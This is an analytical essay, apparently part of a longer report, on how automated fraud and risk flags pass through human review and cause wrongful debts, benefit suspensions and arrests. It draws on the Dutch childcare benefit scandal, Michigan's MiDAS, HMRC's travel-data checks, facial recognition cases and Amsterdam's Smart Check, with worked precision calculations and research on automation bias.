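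If C is the yearly cost, r the share the government reimburses and u the unpaid amount, the proportionate debt is r × u and the all-or-nothing debt is r × C. The second is larger by a factor of C/u, which is 300 in Elena's case, so smaller mistakes led to more disproportionate demands. The rule was also hardest on the poor, because the government reimbursed a larger share of their costs. A wealthy family with the same nursery bill and the same missing €40 would have received only a third of its costs and would owe €4,000.

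Elena's flag was correct, unlike Ana's, because something was wrong with her claim. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent her file to a reviewer, who would still have demanded €11,520. The harm in her case came almost entirely from escalation. When the office had lost a family's documents, the harm began with a false finding, which the same rule then magnified.

### "Intent or gross negligence"

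Amnesty reports that if the office had labelled a parent a fraudster and she had to repay more than €3,000, it automatically added a second label, "intent or gross negligence". Nobody checked what she had intended. The office used the threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

Elena's debt under a proportionate rule would have been far below €3,000. The all-or-nothing rule turned a missed payment into a large debt, which then counted as evidence of bad faith because it exceeded the threshold. The label was much more common for childcare benefit, where the sums were larger, than for rent benefit. Of the model's 26,054 childcare selections, 3,085 (about 12%) received it, compared with 612 of 66,828 (about 1%) for rent benefit. The Benefits Office thinks the threshold may explain the difference.

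Parents with the label could not repay in instalments. Elena would have to find €11,520 at once, and collectors would pursue her as someone who had cheated on purpose. Some families lost their homes, and many marriages broke up. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, although that figure doesn't show how many of the removals were caused by the debts. The government has since promised at least €30,000 in compensation to each parent it wrongly accused.

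### Why an appeal confirmed the debt

Elena could object to the Benefits Office and then go to court, but few parents did. The model's roughly 93,000 selections for both benefits led to 3,700 objections and 334 appeals. In the sample of 600 childcare files, 67 parents had objected or asked for a review, and 46 of them succeeded at least in part. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of different outcomes, so these figures don't give the overall success rate, but they show that the office could correct its decisions when parents challenged them.

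An objection could help a parent who had found a lost document, but it was much less useful to Elena, who had missed a payment. For years, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. A judge who followed that reading only had to ask whether Elena had paid the full cost, so admitting that she hadn't would prove the office's case.

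Each such ruling also made the next appeal harder, because the office could cite the court. Unlike the Australian tribunal, whose rulings against averaging had each changed only one debt, the Dutch court could change the rule for everyone. It upheld the rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law did allow a proportionate calculation. The law hadn't changed, so the court could have read it that way earlier. It apologised to parents in 2021.

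### What the investigations found

The data protection authority began its inquiry after a tip-off in 2017. In July of that year, the tax administration told the authority that nationality was not a criterion for selecting childcare claims for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the Benefits Office admitted that the information given to the authority was incorrect or incomplete.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three violations in its 2020 report. The office had kept data it didn't need on the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, and had unlawfully used nationality both in the model and in its search for organised fraud. The authority also judged both uses of nationality discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, Computable reported.

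A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020. According to Amnesty's summary, the report found that harsh rules left officials little room to consider a family's circumstances, and that for years parents had no chance of proving their innocence. The tax administration also had to recover enough money to cover its fraud detection costs, which created an incentive similar to Robodebt's savings targets. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

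A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), followed in February 2024 and spread the blame more widely. It found that parliament had voted for bad laws, that the press had exaggerated the Bulgarian fraud, and that the Council of State kept approving the all-or-nothing approach after its disastrous consequences were known.

The 2024 inquiry also criticised the model for unequal treatment and for a lack of statistically relevant indicators. Its third criticism was that the office confused the risk of a mistake in an application, which the model was designed to detect, with the risk of fraud. Colin's mismatch became a finding of fraud in a similar way, but in the Dutch case the meaning of the flag changed as well as its weight.

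### Algorithm or law?

Amnesty focuses its report on the model. It argues that using nationality amounted to racial profiling, and that parents couldn't defend themselves against a self-learning system whose reasons even its users couldn't see. The evidence on nationality is strong. But Amnesty also describes the model as "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and doesn't attribute all the harm to it, so the report doesn't support the conclusion that an algorithm ruined tens of thousands of families.

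Bouwmeester, a legal scholar, gives more weight to harsh enforcement and to the failure of parliament and the courts to restrain it. He compares the Dutch case with a Norwegian one, in which the welfare agency applied national rules that conflicted with European law. The agency wrongly demanded at least 2,400 repayments, and courts wrongly convicted 80 people of fraud, all without a risk score. Bouwmeester misdescribes the Dutch algorithm as disproportionately targeting minorities with a second nationality. The data protection authority found that the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. Officials looked at second nationalities elsewhere, including in group investigations.

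*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* provides the best test of the two explanations. The Benefits Office compared 600 childcare files selected by the model with 600 from a simpler list of people who received large benefits. Families on the simpler list fared no better, although they should have if the model was the main source of the harm. Excluding files chosen because the parents were already recognised as victims, there were 146 recognised victims among 500 people selected by the model and 145 among 500 from the other list. Staff telephoned the families selected by the model slightly more often and sent them more reminders.

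The office was investigating itself, although two professors checked the design and results. The study didn't examine whether any decision was correct. Its comparison group had also come under suspicion, so it provides little evidence about families who were never reviewed, and being chosen for review exposed a family to the all-or-nothing rule.

The law and the way officials enforced it explain most of the harm. Under a proportionate rule, Elena would have owed €38.40 no matter how high her score was. The model matters more in explaining who suffered. Without it, the same rule would still have ruined families, but fewer of them might have been poor, single-parent or foreign.

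## Do other automated pipelines fail in the same way?

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal both began in welfare agencies under pressure to recover money, so their similarities might come from welfare politics rather than the staged process. Cases from policing and school security help separate the two explanations, as does a welfare model that Amsterdam tested and then abandoned.

### Michigan's investigators

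MiDAS, the Michigan program behind most of Colin's story, decided many fraud cases without any human involvement but referred others to an investigator. Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people hadn't appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Overall, they reversed about 70%. The better-known reversal rate of 93%, which appeared in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), covers only an early part of the review.

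A flag can be right even if the fraud finding is later reversed. The agency wrote that most of the people it cleared had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. MiDAS had no programming to judge intent, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. It treated silence as fraud, as it did for Colin. The form asked people why they had believed they were entitled to benefits and offered choices such as "I needed the money", according to a 2019 appeal ruling in the legal database vLex. Certain choices also led automatically to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant had indicated that any false information was unintentional.

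The investigators should have caught these mistakes, but they worked from the same "logic trees", or sets of if-then rules, as the computer. In 2017 the agency reported on 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement. It had reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original decision had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In another 7.5%, the agency had received relevant information after its decision and considered it only during the review.

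The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators removed some errors. But MiDAS didn't refer cases to them at random, so the cases they received may have been stronger to begin with.

Before the launch, the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency to let the system recommend decisions and have an examiner review them. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, though that hesitation was probably one of the few checks on fraud findings in the old process.

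Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows that human involvement could add little. An examiner opened a fraud file on her in May 2014, after a former employer claimed that she had quit voluntarily, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She had stopped claiming benefits the year before and, as she later admitted, sometimes deleted the agency's emails. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty, and she discovered the full amount on her credit report.

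### Britain's missing payroll check

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,794 families because travel records suggested they had moved abroad. At least 59% of these families turned out to be eligible or had payroll records that cleared them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives an unusually complete account because HMRC had tried a safer version of the same process the year before.

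The Home Office first compared child benefit records with airline passenger data and picked out claimants who seemed to have spent at least 12 weeks abroad. HMRC removed some obvious mistakes, then wrote to the remaining claimants to suspend their payments and ask for proof of residence. If a claimant didn't reply, it ended the benefit. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK before suspending any payments. The 2025 rollout moved that check to after the suspension.

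| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the rollout, but they weren't available in time, so it brought in temporary workers. At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided that the payroll check required too much judgement for newcomers and moved it to the end. No senior official was responsible for approving the change.

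In the pilot, HMRC found 61% of the people it contacted ineligible, and it took this as support for suspending payments immediately. But that figure came from a process that included the payroll check, which HMRC later removed while keeping the immediate suspensions.

The flags were also less reliable than they looked. Passenger data record an intention to travel, so they included people who had cancelled. One family cancelled because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Others flew out but returned by ferry, or landed in Dublin and drove home to Northern Ireland. The Home Office match also covered five years instead of the pilot's 12 months, an unplanned change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made families more likely to lose benefit for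 a child born after the supposed absence.

Restoring the payroll check would have solved only part of the problem. The check eventually cleared 5,327 (about 38%) of the 14,156 people whose payments HMRC had wrongly or needlessly stopped. Most of the others had to prove their eligibility, and many faced a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. They lost money because HMRC suspended the benefit before hearing from them.

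None of these percentages is an exact measure of precision. The "ineligible" group appears to include people who never replied, just as Robodebt treated a failure to reply as confirmation. On the other hand, HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had moved.

HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October 2025, when calls from claimants rose and MPs and journalists began to ask questions. It stopped opening cases at the end of the month. It then trained its temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. By the end of December it had finished the cases of 93% of the people it found eligible. Robodebt took far longer to correct. This is probably in part because parents notice when a regular payment stops, whereas many people with a Robodebt or a Michigan fraud finding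 didn't know about it until collection began.

Since March 2026, HMRC has checked payroll records first and given people a month to reply before suspending payments. It restarted with only 50 new cases a week. By April, it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

### Arrests after a facial recognition match

In June 2021 security staff at an Oklahoma military base checked Kimberlee Williams's identity and found warrants for her arrest in Maryland, a state she had never visited. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges. Yu and Wessler trace the mistake to a bank in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Williams.

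A bank investigator had sent a security-camera image of a fraud suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the woman had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case, so an untested computer match now looked like the result of a police investigation.

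The detectives' only further check was to compare the photographs themselves. They agreed that the two women looked similar, but the software had selected Williams for that reason. Her social media posts, tagged with locations in Oklahoma, would have been independent evidence, but nobody looked for them.

A police line-up can repeat a facial recognition error. If the software picks an innocent lookalike and police place her photograph among people who resemble the suspect less, a witness is likely to choose her. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. Detroit's police department now forbids officers to request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a line-up.

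Police also used a line-up in the case of Robert Dillon, a Florida man they accused of trying to lure a child. Facial recognition software gave his photograph a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. If the real suspect isn't in the database, even the best match is wrong. A witness picked Dillon out of the line-up two months later, Right on Crime reports.

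A judge who reviews a warrant application could stop such a case, but only if the application includes the relevant facts. Dillon's lawyers allege that police didn't tell the judge that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant where the incident happened, while Dillon lived five hours away. According to the ACLU of Florida, police also didn't mention that a search of licence plate records had not found his car nearby. By these accounts, the judge saw the match and the identification that followed from it, but not the evidence that cast doubt on both.

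When Dillon sued in June 2026, ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* reported 15 known US cases like his. That count can't give an error rate without the total number of searches or arrests. It probably leaves out people who took a plea deal or never learned that software had picked them out.

### The cancelled gun alert

On 20 October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a student's bag of Doritos as a gun. The software, Omnilert, sent an alert at 7:04 p.m. School safety staff and a police department official looked at the image and cancelled the alert by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025).

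But fifteen people had received the alert, including ten from the county police department, The Baltimore Banner reported, citing an inspector general's review. One recipient, the principal, contacted the school's police officer at 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation. The officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Officers pointed guns at the student, Taki Allen, then handcuffed and searched him, he told The Baltimore Banner.

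Unlike Michigan's investigators, the reviewers had the original evidence and judged it correctly. But their decision controlled only one of the two routes to the police. The school system also sends alerts to building staff "for awareness", and the principal could still report one by phone after safety staff had cancelled it. Officers at the scene began to doubt the alert, according to the title of WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, but they had already drawn their weapons.

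The district could hold back the wider notification until the reviewers have finished. In this case, that would have delayed it by about two minutes, which matters a great deal if the gun is real. The district could also require anyone who passes on an alert to check its current status first, which would take only seconds.

Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required police involvement, according to the inspector general. The system's precision may be a little higher, since it could correctly detect a weapon that poses no threat. Even so, people who receive these alerts should expect most to be false.

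### How Amsterdam stopped Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. It gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and sent those scoring above 0.56 to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find problems in a higher share of them.

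Amsterdam first tested its welfare fraud model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that this version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city adjusted the weight of cases in the training data, and most of that difference disappeared.

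The model's flags would also be less reliable if few applicants merited investigation. In one set of results for the original version, it caught about 44% of the Dutch applicants who merited investigation and wrongly flagged 26% of those who didn't. About 60% of its flags were right, but nearly half the people in that sample merited investigation. The city's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applications. If that were also the true share that merited investigation, there would be 70 such applications in every 1,000. The model would catch about 31 of them and wrongly flag about 240 others, so only around 11% of its flags would be right.

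The city then tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It had decided in advance to judge the model on whether it was free of bias and did better than caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model failed on both. It flagged more people than caseworkers did, was no better at finding real problems, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot.

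The test results weren't enough by themselves to end the project. Its manager wanted about another year to improve the model, and an advisory council that included welfare recipients had unsuccessfully asked the city to drop it in March 2022. The outcome depended on an elected official who had the results and the authority to act on them. He later said he would have struggled to defend such a biased system. The childcare scandal had also made that kind of failure politically damaging.

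HMRC had also run a pilot but then changed the process it had tested, whereas Amsterdam tested its changed model again before expanding it. The decision did leave the city with its old manual screening, which its own tests had shown was biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Common causes and unreported cases

In Britain, Maryland and Florida, someone could have disproved the flag with evidence that was already available. HMRC held the payroll records, the detectives could have looked at Williams's posts, and the school's reviewers had already rejected the alert. Checking was harder in Michigan because employers often didn't supply weekly wages, but without that information the agency had no good basis for a fraud finding. A requirement to look at the available evidence before acting would have helped more than additional data.

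These failures happened whether or not the penalty was automated. MiDAS could take a case from flag to collection by itself, but HMRC's staff suspended payments manually, and police officers made the arrests. Software had more effect on the number of people affected. In Britain, a faulty procedure affected thousands of families and a single correction restored thousands of payments, whereas someone in Williams's position has to clear her name individually. Welfare politics can't fully explain these failures, since nobody was trying to recover a benefit from Williams.

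These cases all became public through lawsuits, audits, journalists or an official willing to open the files. A false gun alert that reviewers cancel rarely makes the news, and neither does a facial recognition lead that a detective drops after checking an alibi. We can therefore learn from these cases how errors get through, but not how often. Failures that nobody noticed are missing too. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a fraud scorecard for welfare recipients over two decades, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, but no outsider ever validated its calculations, so its error rate is unknown.

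## When does a second check remove errors?

Michigan's investigators and HMRC's payroll check both cleared people whom a computer had wrongly flagged, but they missed many other errors. How many errors a second check removes depends partly on the checker's accuracy and partly on how often the checker actually judges the case.

Suppose an agency pays benefits to 100,000 people and overpays 2% of them, so 2,000 people owe money and 98,000 don't. A program flags 1,600 of the people who owe money (80%) and wrongly flags 4,900 of the rest (5%). About 25% of its 6,500 flags are correct.

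A reviewer then checks each flagged case against the original wage records, without relying on the program's result. She confirms 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones. That leaves 1,440 real overpayments and 490 false flags, so precision rises to about 75%.

### A reviewer who defers

Now suppose the reviewer accepts the flag without judging the case 70% of the time and is as careful as before with the other 30%. She confirms 97% of the true flags (the 70% plus nine-tenths of the remaining 30%), or 1,552. By the same reasoning, she confirms 73% of the false ones, or 3,577. Precision is about 30%, so having a person review every case has raised it by about five percentage points.

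In general, let T and F be the numbers of true and false flags that reach the reviewer. When she judges a case herself, she confirms a share s of the true flags and a share f of the false ones. If d is the deference rate, then:

- true flags confirmed = T × [d + (1 − d) × s]
- false flags confirmed = F × [d + (1 − d) × f]

Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

| Deference rate | True flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Precision |
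|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,440 | 490 | 75% |
| 10% | 1,456 | 931 | 61% |
| 30% | 1,488 | 1,813 | 45% |
| 50% | 1,520 | 2,695 | 36% |
| 70% | 1,552 | 3,577 | 30% |
| 100% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |

An increase in deference lowers precision most when the reviewer rarely defers. Deferring in only one case in ten nearly doubles the number of people she wrongly confirms, because most of the flags she accepts this way are false. The formula assumes that she defers at random. The harm is smaller than the table suggests if she defers mainly when a flag is obviously right, and probably larger if she defers mainly when a case is confusing.

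Breast screening data provide one estimate of the deference rate, d. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms were read by two people. At a woman's first screening, the second reader agreed with the first reader's decision to recall her 69.8% of the time when the computer hid that decision, and 74.7% of the time when the computer showed it. In the formula, this gap corresponds to a d of about 16%.

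### When silence counts as confirmation

Some agencies write to the person first and treat a missing reply as confirmation, as Colin's did. This has the same effect as deference. Suppose 60% of flagged people don't reply, as in Robodebt's 2015 pilots, and the rate is the same for those who owe money and those who don't. Their cases bypass the reviewer, who judges the other 40% independently. The agency then confirms 1,536 true flags and 3,136 false ones, so its precision is 33%. Even a perfect reviewer could raise this only to about 35%, because 2,940 of the false flags never reach her.

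If the reviewer also defers in 70% of the cases she sees, only 12% of flags get a real review (0.4 × 0.3), and precision falls to 27%.

Silence is weak evidence of a debt even if people who owe money are somewhat more likely to stay silent. Suppose 75% of them do, compared with 60% of people who owe nothing. The silent group then contains 1,200 true flags and 2,940 false ones, so 29% of its members owe money, only slightly more than the 25% among all flagged people. Debtors would have to be about three times as likely as everyone else to ignore the letter for silence to make a debt more likely than not.

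The agency could instead drop every case without a reply. That would bring precision back to 75%, but the agency would confirm only 576 of the 2,000 overpayments, and people who owed money would soon learn to ignore its letters. A better option would be for the reviewer to examine the unanswered cases too, using pay information from the employer, as Centrelink's officers did before Robodebt.

### Checks that share a mistake

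A reviewer can judge every case for herself and still remove few errors. Suppose 4,000 of the 4,900 false flags come from averaged wages, and the file contains only the averages. She compares each average with what the person declared, finds a discrepancy and confirms all 4,000. She also confirms 90 of the other 900 false flags and 1,440 true ones, so her precision is 26%, compared with 30% for a reviewer who defers most of the time but has the original records. Michigan's investigators were in a similar position when they followed the computer's rules.

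Among people who owe nothing, those wrongly flagged by the first check are also more likely to be wrongly flagged by the second. Statisticians call this conditional dependence. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) covers medical tests performed in sequence. Requiring two positive results usually raises precision, but it may not if the results are highly correlated. Often the only figures available come from separate studies of each test, which can't show whether both tests are wrong about the same patients.

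The World Health Organization requires each HIV test to detect at least 99% of infections and to give a negative result for at least 98% of people who don't have HIV. If two such tests make independent errors, a person who tests positive on both has just over a 99% chance of having HIV when 5% of the people tested have it, but only a 96% chance when 1% do. A third positive result raises the chance above 99% again. *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes* (Tippett Barr, Lowrance and colleagues, 2021) says that the organization recommended in 2019 that every country require three positive results, because so many programmes now find HIV in fewer than 5% of the people they test.

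In practice, further tests don't always remove false positives. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* simulated different test sequences using 2,780 samples from six African sites. For the kind of sequence recommended where HIV is common, precision ranged from 75.8% to 100%. Some individual tests performed poorly, and some samples produced false positives on more than one test. Similarly, an AI model checking another's work can make errors on the same cases.

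### More checks, more missed cases

Adding independent checks keeps raising precision. A second reviewer as accurate as the first would leave 1,296 true flags and 49 false ones, a precision of 96%. But the agency would miss 704 of the 2,000 overpayments, compared with 400 after the flag alone. Each stage can only remove cases, so the overall share of overpayments caught is the product of the shares caught at each stage (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648). *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, which applies this rule to tests for tropical diseases, describes the usual compromise of starting with a test that misses few infections and then using one that rarely gives a false positive.

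This trade-off gives an agency a reason to tolerate deference. The reviewer who defers in 70% of cases finds 112 more real overpayments than the independent reviewer, but she also confirms 3,087 more false ones, about 28 for each extra real one. An agency that counts only the money it recovers may not notice these extra errors.

Another independent check therefore protects innocent people when a chain ends in a penalty, but when it ends in a job or a benefit, each check can wrongly reject eligible people. If an applicant must pass five checks and each independently rejects 5% of eligible people, about 23% of eligible people get nothing. Letting a person through if either of two checks approves can reduce these losses. Fanshawe and colleagues call this the OR rule, and it usually lowers precision.

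### Fair stages can make an unfair whole

The people who lose out in such a chain may come mostly from one group, even if every stage is fair by its own standard. One common standard, equal opportunity, requires that qualified people in each group have the same chance of success.

Bower and colleagues show that advantages and disadvantages can multiply across stages. In their example, a company with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants interviews 20 people and hires two. If it gives qualified minority applicants three times everyone else's chance of an interview and then treats all interviewees alike, it will hire 0.5 minority applicants on average. Tripling their chance at the hiring stage instead has the same result. But if the hiring stage cuts their chance to a third of everyone else's, it cancels the advantage from the interview stage, and the average falls to 0.2, the same as with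 equal treatment at both stages.

This multiplication depends on both stages testing for the same quality, and often they don't. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would be good at a job. In the first group 90 have a polished CV, and in the second only 50 do. The company interviews 80% of those with a polished CV and nobody else, then hires half of the good candidates it interviews. It applies the same rates to both groups, yet hires 36 good candidates from the first and 20 from the second.

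*Multi Stage Screening* (Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, 2022) describes a model in which equal opportunity at every stage does guarantee equal opportunity overall. This is consistent with Bower and colleagues' result because "qualified" has one meaning throughout the model, whereas its meaning changes from stage to stage in the CV example.

Blum and colleagues find that a costly last stage can turn a small difference between groups into the complete exclusion of one group. Suppose 52% of the people in group A who pass an early test are qualified, compared with 50% in group B. If interviews are expensive, a company that wants the most hires per interview will interview only people from group A.

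Their remedy for unequal tests is to adjust who advances. If a test passes all qualified people from group A but only 80% of those from group B, the company can advance everyone from B who passes and a random 80% of those from A who pass. Qualified people in both groups then have the same chance of advancing, although some from A are rejected at random. The company also has to know each person's group. A fair rule that ignores groups may be much less accurate, and in some cases it would have to skip the tests.

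Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for some purpose have similar chances. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that decisions which meet this standard separately can violate it together. For example, two women who are equally suited to a job might visit a website with room for one advert. The employer bids to show its advert to each woman 50% of the time. A grocery company bids for the first woman 80% of the time and the second 20%, because the first buys more groceries, and it wins whenever both companies bid. The first woman then sees the job advert 10% of the time and the second 40%. If the website instead tossed a coin to decide which company could bid, each woman would see the job advert 25% of the time.

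According to *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020), a chain of decisions can be arbitrarily unfair even with only two stages. In one of its examples, a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Two equally good recruits can have very different chances of promotion if one joins a weak team and the other a strong one.

The rule that silence counts as confirmation can have a similar effect on claimants. Suppose the program wrongly flags 5% of the people who owe nothing in each of two groups, and the reviewer confirms 10% of the false flags she sees from each group. But 30% of the flagged people in the first group don't reply, compared with 60% in the second, perhaps because people in the second group move house more often. Then 1.85% of the people who owe nothing in the first group and 3.2% in the second end up with a false debt. Separate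 audits of the program and the reviewer would find no difference between the groups.

### When a system learns from its own flags

As with Robodebt and the Dutch model, the share of flags an agency confirms can't measure a program's precision. With 70% deference, the agency in the example confirms 5,129 of 6,500 flags, or 79%, although only 25% of the flags are right. With an independent reviewer, the confirmation rate would be 30%, so a better check would make the program look less precise. If the agency retrains the program on the 5,129 confirmed cases, 70% of its examples of overpayment will be people who owed nothing.

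The agency also learns nothing about the 93,500 people it didn't flag, 400 of whom owe money. Its records include only the overpayments that the program caught, so the program would appear to catch them all. This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues described in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases him, so nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medicine has an older name, verification bias, for a closely related problem that arises when only some patients receive the definitive test.

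Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution uses the differences between judges. The most lenient judges release many defendants, so the outcomes of most of their cases are known. Researchers can have an algorithm choose which of those released defendants to detain until it is as strict as a tougher judge, then compare it with that judge. This works only if the judges see similar defendants. If judges also act on information missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaves in court, the data may support only a range of possible values for an algorithm's accuracy and fairness, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

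A benefits agency could more simply check some unflagged people at random. But only about one in 234 of them owes money, so checking 1,000 would find about four overpayments, too few for a reliable estimate. A useful sample might have to be larger than the list of flagged people.

Retraining a model only on the cases it selected can make it worse even if the population never changes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example, equivalent to a lender whose applicants would all repay. The lender's first model rejects 90% of them. Every loan it makes is repaid, so retraining only strengthens the rule, and the lender never learns that the rejected applicants would have repaid too. The paper's remedy is to keep rejected applicants in the training data, with a lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each,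 and to choose the model that does best in the worst case. In simulated lending, this did nearly as well as a lender that knew every outcome. However, it depends on having sensible limits for people the lender has never lent to.

Feedback can be even stronger when a system decides where to collect data next. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. They modelled it as an urn of red and black balls, with each colour standing for recorded crimes in one of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the matching area. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. They record nothing about the area they didn't visit.

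If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so it can be far from even. If police find a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%, whereas a split in proportion to crime would send B about 52%.

Reports from residents weaken this loop because they don't depend on where the police go. The formula in the paper gives area B about 54% of patrols if accurate reports carry half the weight in the data, and 62% if they carry a tenth. Ensign and colleagues can remove the loop by giving a discovered crime less weight in areas where the system sends police more often.

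An AI agent can have the same problem if it learns from its own actions. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers a design in which one component predicts how useful each proposed action would be and lets only the promising ones go ahead. If it wrongly scores an action as useless, the agent never tries that action, so nothing corrects the score. The proposed remedy is to give every action at least a small chance of going ahead. This is riskier than randomly checking claimants, because the agent would sometimes have to perform an action that the component had rejected. An agency can check claimants without affecting anyone's benefits.

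## Why do human reviewers let wrong flags through?

A reviewer who confirms a wrong flag may have trusted the computer over the evidence in front of her, or she may never have had that evidence. She may have had only forty seconds for the case, or known that her manager would ask questions only if she cleared it. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, training staff to distrust the computer won't help a reviewer whose file contains only the computer's figures.

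### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on a wrong flag or miss a problem the system didn't flag. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Wrong AI suggestions can strongly influence reviewers even when the original evidence is on the screen. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for signs of cancer, with an AI suggesting ratings. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.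 For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The right suggestions probably improved accuracy, so these gaps overstate how much the wrong ones reduced it compared with working unaided.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found a much weaker effect in an easier task. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public, all young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, received advice, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could check the answer against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the public changed about 18% of their answers to match it and the cadets changed 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets' training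 may explain the difference, but they also took the survey three years after the public did, when more people had used AI.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and had no reason to switch, so it is weak evidence of distrust in algorithms.

People may defer to a machine for much the same reasons they defer to a colleague. The cadets changed their answers almost as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1% of the time) as after advice from an AI (6.5%). In an earlier medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate under either label.

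### Selective adherence

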